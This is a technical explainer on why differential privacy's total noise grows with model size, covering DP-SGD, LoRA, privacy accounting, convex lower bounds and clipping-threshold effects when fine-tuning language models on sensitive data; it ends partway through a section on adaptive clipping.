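# Why differential privacy's noise grows with model size, and what that means for fine-tuning language models on sensitive data

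## Fine-tuning on private text and the algorithm that protects it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. The standard method for training a neural network within that limit adds random noise to each parameter's update, so a network with more parameters receives more noise in total. For years most researchers took this to mean that private training would fail for large models. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) challenged that belief in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* by fine-tuning pretrained language models with hundreds of millions of parameters under differential privacy. The models performed well, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones.

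### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A model has from hundreds of millions to many billions of them. For each training example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the true next tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient of that loss, a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, each using the average gradient of a small random batch of examples.

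Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large general corpus and gives the model broad knowledge of language. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of texts for a particular purpose. These texts are often sensitive, such as a clinic's notes or a bank's customer emails.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, considered this prohibitively expensive for a model like GPT-3, where every task would need its own copy of 175 billion parameters. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

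$$W + BA$$

If W is a d_out by d_in matrix, then B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, so each matrix W requires r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers instead of d_in · d_out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which A starts with small random values and B with zeros, so the correction BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

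### What a fine-tuned model can reveal

Privacy researchers distinguish two attacks on such models. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive, for example if the training data came from an HIV clinic. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output private content they did not already have.

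*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a strong attack of the first kind. It compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, using only the tokens in a text where the fine-tuned model's best guess is wrong. If fine-tuning still raised the probabilities of the correct tokens much more than it lowered them, the text was probably in the training set. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, the attack identified 99.0% of the news passages used in full fine-tuning of Llama-2 7B, compared with 17.6% after LoRA. LoRA leaked less in this test, but the paper tried only one LoRA configuration, and another attack might detect more.

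In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often private data could be extracted from fine-tuned models. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with roughly one to two billion parameters, repeating each value between one and fifty times, and trained with LoRA. They then prompted each model with the words that had preceded a value and checked whether the value appeared in the output. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9% of the values repeated five times and 88.1% of those repeated ten times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the values repeated ten times or fewer, but 61.7% of those repeated fifty times.

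Models can also reproduce real records, not just planted strings. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from family practices. They prompted it with a patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice, all of which an appointment reminder might show. In 95.9% of cases, the generated note contained a verbatim passage of at least 30 tokens from that patient's records. Some of this is harmless, since 36% of the memorized tokens were template text.

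Noor and colleagues also repeated their experiment with differentially private training, and none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. But accuracy on MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Part of that loss may have been avoidable, because they used the same small batch size and learning rate in the private and non-private runs. Li and colleagues had found that settings carried over from ordinary fine-tuning make private training perform worse than it needs to.

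### The guarantee

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. Adding or removing a record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 20 at ε = 3 and about 148 at ε = 5. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) treats δ as a failure probability that should be a millionth or less, and mentions an ε of around 1. Work on language models often uses looser limits. Li and colleagues, for example, used ε of 3 and 8, with δ equal to one over twice the number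 of training records.

The definition limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to declare "this record was in the data". If the attacker is wrong 1% of the time when the record was absent, then when it was present the attacker can be right at most about 2.7% of the time at ε = 1, and about 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 5 the formal limit is above 99%, so it rules out almost nothing. Yet the membership attack that Noor and colleagues ran on their ε = 5 models did no better than guessing. A wide gap like this is normal, because the guarantee covers every possible attack and the worst possible data, while an experiment measures only the attacks somebody thought to try.

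The privacy guarantee depends on what we choose to count as one record, such as a document or everything one person contributed. In Noor and colleagues' data, each copy of a phone number was a separate record, so the formal ε = 5 covered a single copy, not all fifty.

### Noise, composition and post-processing

Suppose the computation is a function f that turns a dataset into a vector of numbers. Its sensitivity Δ is the greatest distance that f's output can move when one record comes or goes:

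$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert$$

The double bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σΔ to each entry of f(D) and releases the result. The noise multiplier σ is the noise's standard deviation relative to Δ, the most that one record can change f(D).

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how many times likelier that output was with the record than without it. Steinke shows that under Gaussian noise the worst-case privacy loss is also normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ in the present notation. This loss has no upper bound, since an extreme draw of the noise can always reveal a record, so the Gaussian mechanism needs a δ. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability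 at most δ. A single release with σ = 4 therefore satisfies the definition with ε of about 1.2 and δ of one in a million.

Training uses the same data thousands of times, so the total privacy loss must be bounded. The simplest rule, basic composition, adds the guarantees: algorithms with guarantees ε₁, ε₂ and so on jointly satisfy the sum of the ε's, and any δ's add as well. With δ = 0, no better bound is possible in general. Steinke gives an example with k releases in which the total loss reaches this sum, but only on outputs that occur with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Allowing a small δ lets the analyst ignore such rare outputs and prove much better bounds. For repeated Gaussian releases, the mean privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of releases, while its spread grows only with the square root of that number.

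Post-processing is the other property that private training relies on. Anything computed from a private output without using the data again keeps the same ε and δ. A developer can publish a privately trained model, merge its LoRA matrices or generate a million texts from it without further privacy loss.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD applies the Gaussian mechanism to the gradient at every training step. Song and colleagues proposed differentially private SGD in 2013, and Abadi and colleagues gave the method its standard form for deep learning in 2016, along with a much tighter way of adding up the privacy losses. The symbols below keep their meaning from here on. (B was a matrix in the LoRA formula; standing alone, it is the batch size.)

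| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | number of trainable parameters; under LoRA, only the entries of the added matrices |
| n | number of records in the training set |
| B | batch size, the expected number of records in one step |
| C | clipping threshold, the greatest length an example's gradient may have |
| σ | noise multiplier, the noise's standard deviation per parameter divided by C |
| T | number of training steps |

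A step then runs as follows, in the form that Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, give for current practice.

1. Draw a random batch. In the most common scheme each record enters independently with probability B/n.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each example in the batch separately. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
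4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a noise vector z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), which means independent normal noise with standard deviation σC on each of the d entries.
6. Divide by B and move the parameters θ against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

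A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping the sum would have unbounded sensitivity. After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, so the noise in step 5 is exactly what the Gaussian mechanism prescribes for Δ = C. Choosing C is a separate problem. Clipping without noise provides no privacy guarantee, and Noor and colleagues tested it as a separate condition. It delayed extraction in some models, but at fifty repetitions they still extracted every planted value from LLaMA-3.2-1B, and they extracted more from Gemma-3-1B than they had without clipping.

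Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter. DP-Adam runs Adam on the same noisy average gradient that DP-SGD would use. Adam's computations on that gradient cause no further privacy loss, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

### What sets σ

A privacy accountant is a program that tracks the total privacy loss. Given σ, the sampling rate B/n, the number of steps T and a chosen δ, it computes an ε that the whole run satisfies. In practice, developers fix ε first and search for the smallest σ that meets it. Random sampling greatly reduces ε. If every record took part in every one of 1,000 steps at σ = 1, the mean privacy loss would be 500 and the resulting ε above 600, which is too large to give any useful protection. If each record instead enters a step with probability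 1%, and nobody outside knows which steps, ε drops to the low single digits.

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) describes two kinds of accountant in the software libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy. One tracks a summary of the privacy loss (its Rényi divergence), and the other tracks the entire distribution. The second kind usually gives a smaller ε, but Bok found settings with fixed-size batches where an improved version of the first gives a smaller one. Bok also uses a different definition of neighbouring datasets, in which one record replaces another. A replacement can move the clipped sum by 2C instead of C, so two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition.

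The geometry of the noise explains why the accountant's inputs do not include the number of parameters, d. Suppose removing a record shifts the clipped sum by a vector of length at most C. The Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until the shift lies along the first one. Along the other d − 1 axes, the output has the same distribution with or without the record, so those axes cancel out of the likelihood ratio. This leaves two bell curves of width σC whose centres are at most C apart, and the comparison between them depends only on σ. Random batches complicate the argument but do not make the result depend on d. In Bok's setting, the worst case for a step is a pair of two-dimensional distributions, however many parameters the model has.

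A model with a billion trainable parameters therefore needs the same σ as one with a thousand, given the same ε, δ, B/n and T. But the algorithm adds independent noise to each parameter's gradient, so the length of the whole noise vector grows as σC√d.

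## Why total noise grows with the number of parameters (2011–2016)

DP-SGD adds independent noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d entries of the summed gradient. The squared length of the noise vector z is the sum of its d squared entries, and each of those averages σ²C². So

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = d\,\sigma^2C^2, \qquad \lVert z\rVert \approx \sigma C\sqrt{d}$$

The approximation is very good for large d, because the length varies from draw to draw by only about 0.7σC, however many parameters there are. With a million parameters, the length is almost always within a fraction of a percent of 1,000σC.

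The gradient doesn't grow in this way. Each clipped gradient has length at most C, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so the average clipped gradient also has length at most C. Dividing the noise by the batch size B gives a noise length of σC√d/B. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the average clipped gradient divided by the length of the noise on it, so

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sigma C\sqrt{d}/B} \;=\; \frac{B}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

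C cancels out of this upper limit, though the choice of C still affects how close a real run comes to it.

### A worked example

If C = 1, σ = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise-batch ratio σC/B is 0.001, which is the standard deviation of the noise on every parameter of every model. The number of trained parameters, d, is 4.2 million for LoRA at rank 16 on thirty-two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, about 125 million for full fine-tuning of a small language model, and about 7 billion for full fine-tuning of a model like Llama-2 7B.

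| Trained parameters (d) | Noise on each parameter | Each entry of a length-1 gradient with equal entries | Length of the noise | Highest possible signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 0.001 | 0.00049 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 125 million | 0.001 | 0.000089 | 11 | 0.089 |
| 7 billion | 0.001 | 0.000012 | 84 | 0.012 |

All three rows have the same privacy guarantee and the same noise on each parameter. The signal per parameter falls as the model grows because clipping limits the whole gradient to a length of 1, and a larger model divides that length among more entries. Real signal-to-noise ratios are even lower because the gradients of different examples point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged.

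A network can still learn when the ratio is below 1, because the noise is drawn afresh at every step, while the gradient often points roughly the same way for many steps. Over T steps, the accumulated noise grows in proportion to √T, while a steady gradient adds up in proportion to T. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues trained a network of about 70,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, with σ = 4, a batch size of 600 and the gradient clipped at 4 in each of two layers. By the formula above, the noise at each step had a length of about 7, while the clipped gradient could not exceed 5.7. The network still classified 95% of the test digits correctly at ε = 2, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training.

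### What larger batches change

If B rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and σ stays at 1, the three noise lengths fall tenfold, to 0.2, 1.1 and 8.4. At B = 100,000, even the 7-billion-parameter model would have noise of length 0.84, below the maximum possible signal. But a clinic with 20,000 notes cannot draw a batch of 100,000. Larger batches also use each record more often, so σ must rise to keep the same ε.

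Abadi and colleagues proved how fast a sufficient σ grows. For some constant c, and as long as ε is small enough relative to (B/n)²T, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\sigma \;\ge\; c\,\frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The moments accountant in "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" (2016) gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps and ε = 2.55 after 40,000, with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These values are the same for a network of any size.

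If training makes a fixed number of passes over the data, a tenfold larger batch means a tenth as many steps, and the σ in this formula rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The noise on the average gradient then falls by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10, so the lengths in the example become 0.65, 3.5 and 26. If the number of steps is fixed instead, this σ rises tenfold and the noise on the average gradient doesn't fall.

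This pattern holds when σ is large. When σ is around 1 or below, σ rises more slowly than the batch size, so larger batches help more. Li and colleagues calculated σn/B for several fixed numbers of steps and found that it fell as the sampling rate rose. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn tables into sentences. Larger batches gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio over the first 30 steps, and up to a point, runs with higher early ratios produced better models.

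Dividing the formula for σ by B shows what limits the gain:

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} \;\ge\; c\,C\,\frac{\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

The batch size cancels out. Once batches are large enough for this formula to determine σ, making them larger no longer reduces the noise per step at a given T, but adding more records does.

### Why every direction needs noise

Noise is added in all d directions because the guarantee has to hold for every record that could be added or removed, including records the developer has never seen. Only the noise along a person's own gradient hides that person's record, and different people's gradients point in different directions.

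If a developer left one direction free of noise, the update would reveal the exact component of the clipped sum in that direction. Any record whose gradient had a component there would change that value. An attacker who knew the other records could detect the change with certainty, so no finite ε would bound the privacy loss.

Such cases are easy to find in text. If a model has a separate vector for each input token, the gradient for a token's vector is zero unless the token occurs in the batch. If only one patient has a certain rare surname, a noise-free update to that surname's vector would show that the patient's record was in the batch.

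The developer also cannot look at the gradients and add noise only in the directions they use, because the list of directions would then depend on the private data. The rare surname's direction would be on the list only if the patient's record was in the data. A developer who wants fewer noisy directions must either choose them without the private data or use part of the privacy budget to make the choice. LoRA takes the first approach by fixing a small set of trainable parameters in advance. According to *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2024), noise on a few added parameters leaves the pretrained weights undisturbed in most directions, whereas full private fine-tuning disturbs them in all directions and may erase some of what the model learned in pretraining.

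### The first bounds for convex losses

To determine how the length of the noise affects accuracy, theorists studied convex losses. These are bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, which makes it possible to prove how far noise can push an algorithm from the best solution.

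*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; published in a journal in 2011) analysed linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which have one weight per input feature, so d is the number of features. The first of its two methods trains the classifier as usual, then adds a random vector to the finished weights. The second adds a random linear term to the loss before minimizing it, and usually gave better results. Both satisfy pure differential privacy, the stricter guarantee with δ = 0.

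Their noise has a uniformly random direction, and its density falls exponentially with its length. High-dimensional space has far more volume at a large radius than at a small one, so most draws are long. The average length grows in proportion to d, rather than √d as with Gaussian noise.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then calculated how many records are enough to come within α of the loss of a reference classifier. Leaving out constants, the requirement that comes from privacy is

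$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{d\,\log(d/\gamma)\,\lVert f_0\rVert}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}$$

where γ is the allowed chance of missing the target and ‖f₀‖ is the length of the reference classifier's weight vector. Ordinary training has a requirement of its own, of order ‖f₀‖² log(1/γ)/α², which does not contain d. For the second method, the number of records must exceed the larger of these two (and a third term that is also free of d). With few features, privacy may therefore require no extra data. With many, the data requirement grows slightly faster than the number of features.

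### The square-root bound

Allowing a small δ replaces d by √d. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that match up to logarithmic factors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, state the result in its tight form:

$$\text{excess risk} \;=\; \Theta\!\left(\frac{G\,D\,\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

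Excess risk is the private model's average loss on the training data minus the lowest average loss available. Θ means that, up to constant factors, some private algorithm achieves this rate on every dataset and no private algorithm can do better on all of them. The other new symbols are these:

- G is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which one example's loss can change as the parameters move. Every gradient then has length at most G, so G does the work that clipping does in DP-SGD.
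- D is the diameter of the set of parameter values the algorithm may choose from. (It stood for a dataset in the definition of differential privacy, and from here on it is the diameter.)

The upper bound follows from the length of the noise. Bassily and colleagues analysed a form of DP-SGD that draws one record per step and takes n² steps. Each step adds noise with some standard deviation s to each parameter, where s is G/ε times logarithmic factors. The expected squared length of a noisy gradient is then at most G² + ds². For convex losses, a standard theorem limits the excess risk of SGD after T steps to about

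$$\frac{D\,\sqrt{G^2 + d s^2}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

again up to a logarithm. With T = n² the denominator is n. For large d the noise term ds² dominates, and the expression becomes roughly Ds√d/n, which is GD√d/(nε) times logarithmic factors. The √d in the final bound is thus the same √d as in the length of the noise vector. The noise at any one step can be far longer than the gradient, but averaging over n² steps brings its effect down to this level.

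No two points in the allowed set can differ in loss by more than GD, so the bound is informative only when n exceeds √(d log(1/δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring the constant factor, that threshold is about 7,600 records for 4.2 million parameters, 42,000 for 125 million and 311,000 for 7 billion. Keeping the excess risk below a tenth of GD takes ten times as many records. More data can therefore offset more dimensions, and a hundredfold increase in d requires only ten times as many records.

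Bassily and colleagues also covered pure differential privacy and strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Their bounds on the average loss, with G = D = 1 and logarithms omitted, are as follows.

| Guarantee | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (δ = 0) | d/(nε) | d²/(n²ε²) |
| (ε, δ) | √d/(nε) | d/(n²ε²) |

Each entry in the right-hand column is the square of the entry to its left, so it is smaller when that entry is below 1. Strong convexity therefore makes the problem easier, but it doesn't remove the dependence on d.

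For unseen data from the same source, the rate has one more term. Li, Liu and colleagues give it as GD times the sum of 1/√n and √(d log(1/δ))/(nε). The 1/√n term is the ordinary error from having only a sample, which is present even without privacy. The privacy term shrinks faster as n grows, and becomes the smaller of the two once n exceeds about d log(1/δ)/ε². For 4.2 million parameters at ε = 1 and the same δ, that would take nearly 60 million records.

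### The fingerprinting argument

The lower bound covers every private algorithm, not only DP-SGD. To prove it, Bassily and colleagues used a very simple loss. Each record x is a vector of length 1 with d entries, each either +1/√d or −1/√d. The parameters θ have length at most 1, and the loss on a record is the negative inner product −⟨θ, x⟩. The average loss is lowest when θ points in the same direction as the average record, so an algorithm that reaches a low loss has estimated that direction, and with it the average of the data. If no private algorithm can estimate averages well in high dimensions, none can minimize this loss well either.

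Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, had already shown that private algorithms cannot estimate such averages from too few records. They used fingerprinting codes, a tool from copyright protection. A film distributor hides a different string of d bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. Several customers may compare their copies and combine them into a pirated one. They can pick either bit where their copies differ, but they cannot detect a bit that is the same in all their copies, so the pirated copy keeps it. A fingerprinting code consists of the codewords and a tracing algorithm that, given the pirated copy's bits, identifies at least one pirate with high probability and almost never accuses an innocent customer.

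Let each codeword be one person's record in a dataset with n people and d yes-or-no attributes. For the proof, suppose an algorithm publishes the fraction of people who have each attribute, and every published fraction is within 1/3 of its true value.

1. Round each published fraction to 0 or 1. If everyone has an attribute, the true fraction is 1, the published one is at least 2/3, and it rounds to 1. If nobody has it, it rounds to 0. The rounded string therefore agrees with the records wherever they all agree, just as a pirated copy would.
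2. Run the tracing algorithm on that string. It almost always identifies someone in the dataset, and there are only n people, so it must pick some particular person with probability of order 1/n or more.
3. Replace that person's record with a blank and repeat. The person is now innocent, and the code can keep the chance of a false accusation far below 1/n.
4. If ε is a constant and δ is far below 1/n, differential privacy does not allow the probability to change this much, so the publishing algorithm was not private.

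The argument works whenever a fingerprinting code for n people with d-bit codewords exists. Gábor Tardos had constructed codes whose length is about n², up to logarithms. A rough calculation explains the square. Each person gets a score that measures how well their bits match the published answers. Accurate answers must be correlated with the records as a group, and each member accounts on average for about 1/n of that correlation per attribute. Over d attributes, a member's score is therefore about d/n, while an outsider's score fluctuates around zero by about √d. Members stand out once d/n exceeds √d, or equivalently once d exceeds n².

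A private algorithm needs at least about √d records to estimate the averages of d attributes even to within 1/3. Without privacy, on the order of log d records are enough to estimate the same population averages. For a million attributes, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 records with privacy and 14 without.

This proof is also a membership inference attack. Bun and colleagues note that it closely resembles a 2008 attack in which Homer and colleagues detected individuals in published genetic statistics.

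Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, added the dependence on δ. For an average error of α per attribute, they proved that

$$n \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

Their proof gives the algorithm a dataset in which every codeword appears k times. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee of about kε for a group of k records, which remains meaningful until k reaches about log(1/δ)/ε. The tracing attack then applies to only n/k distinct people, which makes the requirement on n stricter. Adding independent noise to each average already achieves this rate up to a constant factor, so no other method can reduce the average error by more than that factor.

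### What "worst case" and "convex" leave open

The lower bound is a worst-case result: every private algorithm does badly on some dataset. The proof builds its datasets from fingerprinting codewords, in which every attribute matters equally. The gradient of the linear loss is the record with its sign reversed, so the gradients spread evenly over all d directions. Fine-tuning data was not designed to expose its members in this way, and its gradients may be concentrated in far fewer directions. Concentration alone is not enough to avoid the lower bound, since Li, Liu and colleagues point out that when the parameters are restricted to a bounded set, it holds even for gradients confined to a few dimensions. Without that restriction, some problems have bounds that don't depend on d.

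The upper bound doesn't apply to training a neural network, because the network's loss is not convex. The lower bound applies to any family of problems that includes the linear losses above, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a particular pretrained network on a particular set of documents is one of the hard cases.

Excess risk compares a private model with the best model of the same size, but a developer cares about the private model's total loss, and larger models can usually reach a lower loss. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.0 for a small model and 0.7 for a large one, and privacy adds 0.1 to the first and 0.3 to the second. Privacy adds three times as much loss to the large model, but its total loss is still lower, at 1.0 compared with 1.1. A developer cannot use the theorems to determine which of two real models will have the lower total loss.

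Early experiments gave mixed results on whether larger networks are less accurate under private training. Abadi and colleagues thought that widening their digit-recognition network might reduce its accuracy because the noise would grow. Accuracy did not fall, and they suggested, without an explanation, that larger networks might tolerate noise better. However, Yu and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2021 in which smaller, simpler models were more accurate under private training in several settings.

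## How the clipping threshold sets the noise (2016–2026)

The upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, B/(σ√d), is the same for every clipping threshold C. But a training run reaches that limit only if every clipped gradient has length C and all of them point the same way. A threshold that is too high keeps the run far below the limit, because raising C further adds noise without making the gradients longer. A low threshold avoids this, but it can make the average gradient point in the wrong direction.

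### Thresholds above and below the gradient lengths

Suppose every gradient in a batch has length 0.5. A clipping threshold of C = 10 or C = 0.5 leaves them all unchanged, but C = 10 adds twenty times as much noise.

The table uses the earlier LoRA example (4.2 million trained parameters, σ = 1, B = 1,000) and assumes that all the gradients have length 0.5 and the same direction. Lowering the clipping threshold C below 0.5 shortens every gradient to length C and shrinks the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change.

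| C | Length of the average clipped gradient | Length of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.49 |

Real gradients differ in length. If they all point the same way, the ratio equals its upper limit times the average of min(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). For example, if half the gradients have length 0.2 and half have length 2, that average is 0.55 at C = 2, 0.6 at C = 1 and 1 at C = 0.2. Lowering C improves the ratio only until every gradient is clipped. When the gradients point in different directions, the effect is harder to predict because clipping also changes how much each example counts in the average gradient.

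Li and colleagues found that low thresholds work well in practice. They trained their best language models with a threshold C so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training.

### The threshold as a learning rate

If C is below the length of every gradient, each clipped gradient is C·gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖, and the DP-SGD update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta\,C}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert} + \sigma\,\xi\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

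The threshold C now appears only in the product ηC, where η is the learning rate, so halving C and doubling η gives exactly the same run. A developer who lowers C from 1 to 0.1 without changing η cuts the effective learning rate tenfold, and may wrongly blame clipping for the slow training that follows. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes how De and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by merging C into the learning rate and tuning the two together.

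With Adam, even the learning-rate effect nearly disappears. Adam keeps a running average m of the noisy gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \gamma}$$

where γ is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every noisy gradient by the same number multiplies m and √v by that number too, so it cancels. Only γ stays fixed. In the example above, the noise on each parameter is 0.001C, so γ would start to matter only when C was around 10⁻⁵.

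With typical privacy settings, the noise also makes Adam behave much like SGD with momentum. *DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) cites a result by Tang and colleagues that the noise adds about (σC/B)² to every entry of v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. This term dominates at those settings, so Adam divides every parameter's average gradient by roughly the same number, σC/B, and loses most of its ability to adapt the step size to each parameter. If C is already above the gradient lengths, raising it further also shrinks the useful part of each step. A larger learning rate can undo the shrinkage, but it enlarges the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

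### Clipping bias

Suppose a model has one parameter and three examples whose gradients are 4, −1 and −1. Their average is 2/3, so an ordinary step lowers the parameter. Clipping at C = 1 changes the gradients to 1, −1 and −1, whose average is −1/3, so the step raises the parameter and increases the loss. The noise partly cancels over many steps, but this error recurs whenever the gradients have the same pattern.

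To see where training ends up, let these be the gradients at θ = 0 of three losses: ½(θ + 4)², and ½(θ − 1)² twice. The average loss is lowest at θ = −2/3, which is the mean of −4, 1 and 1. With clipping, and with small enough steps, training instead settles at

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{C}{2} \qquad \text{for } C \le \tfrac{10}{3}$$

At C = 10/3 this is the true minimum. At C = 1 it is 0.5, and as C approaches zero it approaches 1, the median of the three values. Clipping reduces the influence of the unusual record at −4, as the privacy guarantee requires, but it also moves the result away from the true minimum.

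There are conditions under which the bias does little harm. If all the gradients point the same way, clipping changes only the length of their average. Chen, Wu and Hong showed in 2020 that symmetry also helps. Suppose the gradients come in equally likely pairs a and b that lie on opposite sides of the true average, at the same distance from it. The sum a + b then points along the true average. If clipping shortens both to length C, the inner product of their clipped sum with a + b is

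$$C\,\bigl(\lVert a\rVert + \lVert b\rVert\bigr)(1 + \cos\varphi) \;\ge\; 0$$

where φ is the angle between them. The result also holds when clipping shortens only one of the two. The clipped average can therefore be too short, but it cannot point against the true gradient. For example, the gradients 3, 1 and −1 are symmetric around 1, and clipping them at C = 1 gives an average of 1/3, which has the right sign. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding Gaussian noise to the gradients before clipping, which makes their distribution more symmetric.

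In 2023, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich gave a condition that does not require symmetry. If individual gradients deviate from their average by a typical distance s, clipped SGD can stall at a point where the true gradient still has a length of order min(s, s²/C), where C is the clipping threshold. This bias is small when the examples largely agree, or when C is large compared with s². DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, so s is the spread between single examples. Larger batches reduce the noise on the average but do not change this spread, so they do not reduce the bias.

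Theorists have also studied gradients with heavy tails, where very long gradients are fairly common. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing guarantees of convergence with high probability typically require C to increase with the number of steps. In private training, the noise would then increase too. The paper's analysis allows any clipping level.

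The bias affects some records more than others. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn et al., 2025) reports that clipping can suppress the larger gradients that come from difficult examples, and that private training often affects minority groups differently from the rest. A clinic's notes on patients with rare conditions, for instance, could produce large gradients because the model predicts them badly. A low threshold would then slow the model's learning on those notes.

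### Choosing the threshold during training

Abadi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that developers set the clipping threshold C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. This keeps the noise in proportion to a typical gradient. But the median depends on the private records, so measuring it uses some of the privacy budget unless the developer estimates it from public data.

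Andrew and colleagues made the measurement private and repeated it throughout training. At each step their method counts the gradients no longer than C, adds noise to the count, and converts it to a fraction p. It then moves C towards the length that a chosen fraction q of the gradients fall below:

$$C \leftarrow C \cdot e^{-\eta_C (p - q)}$$

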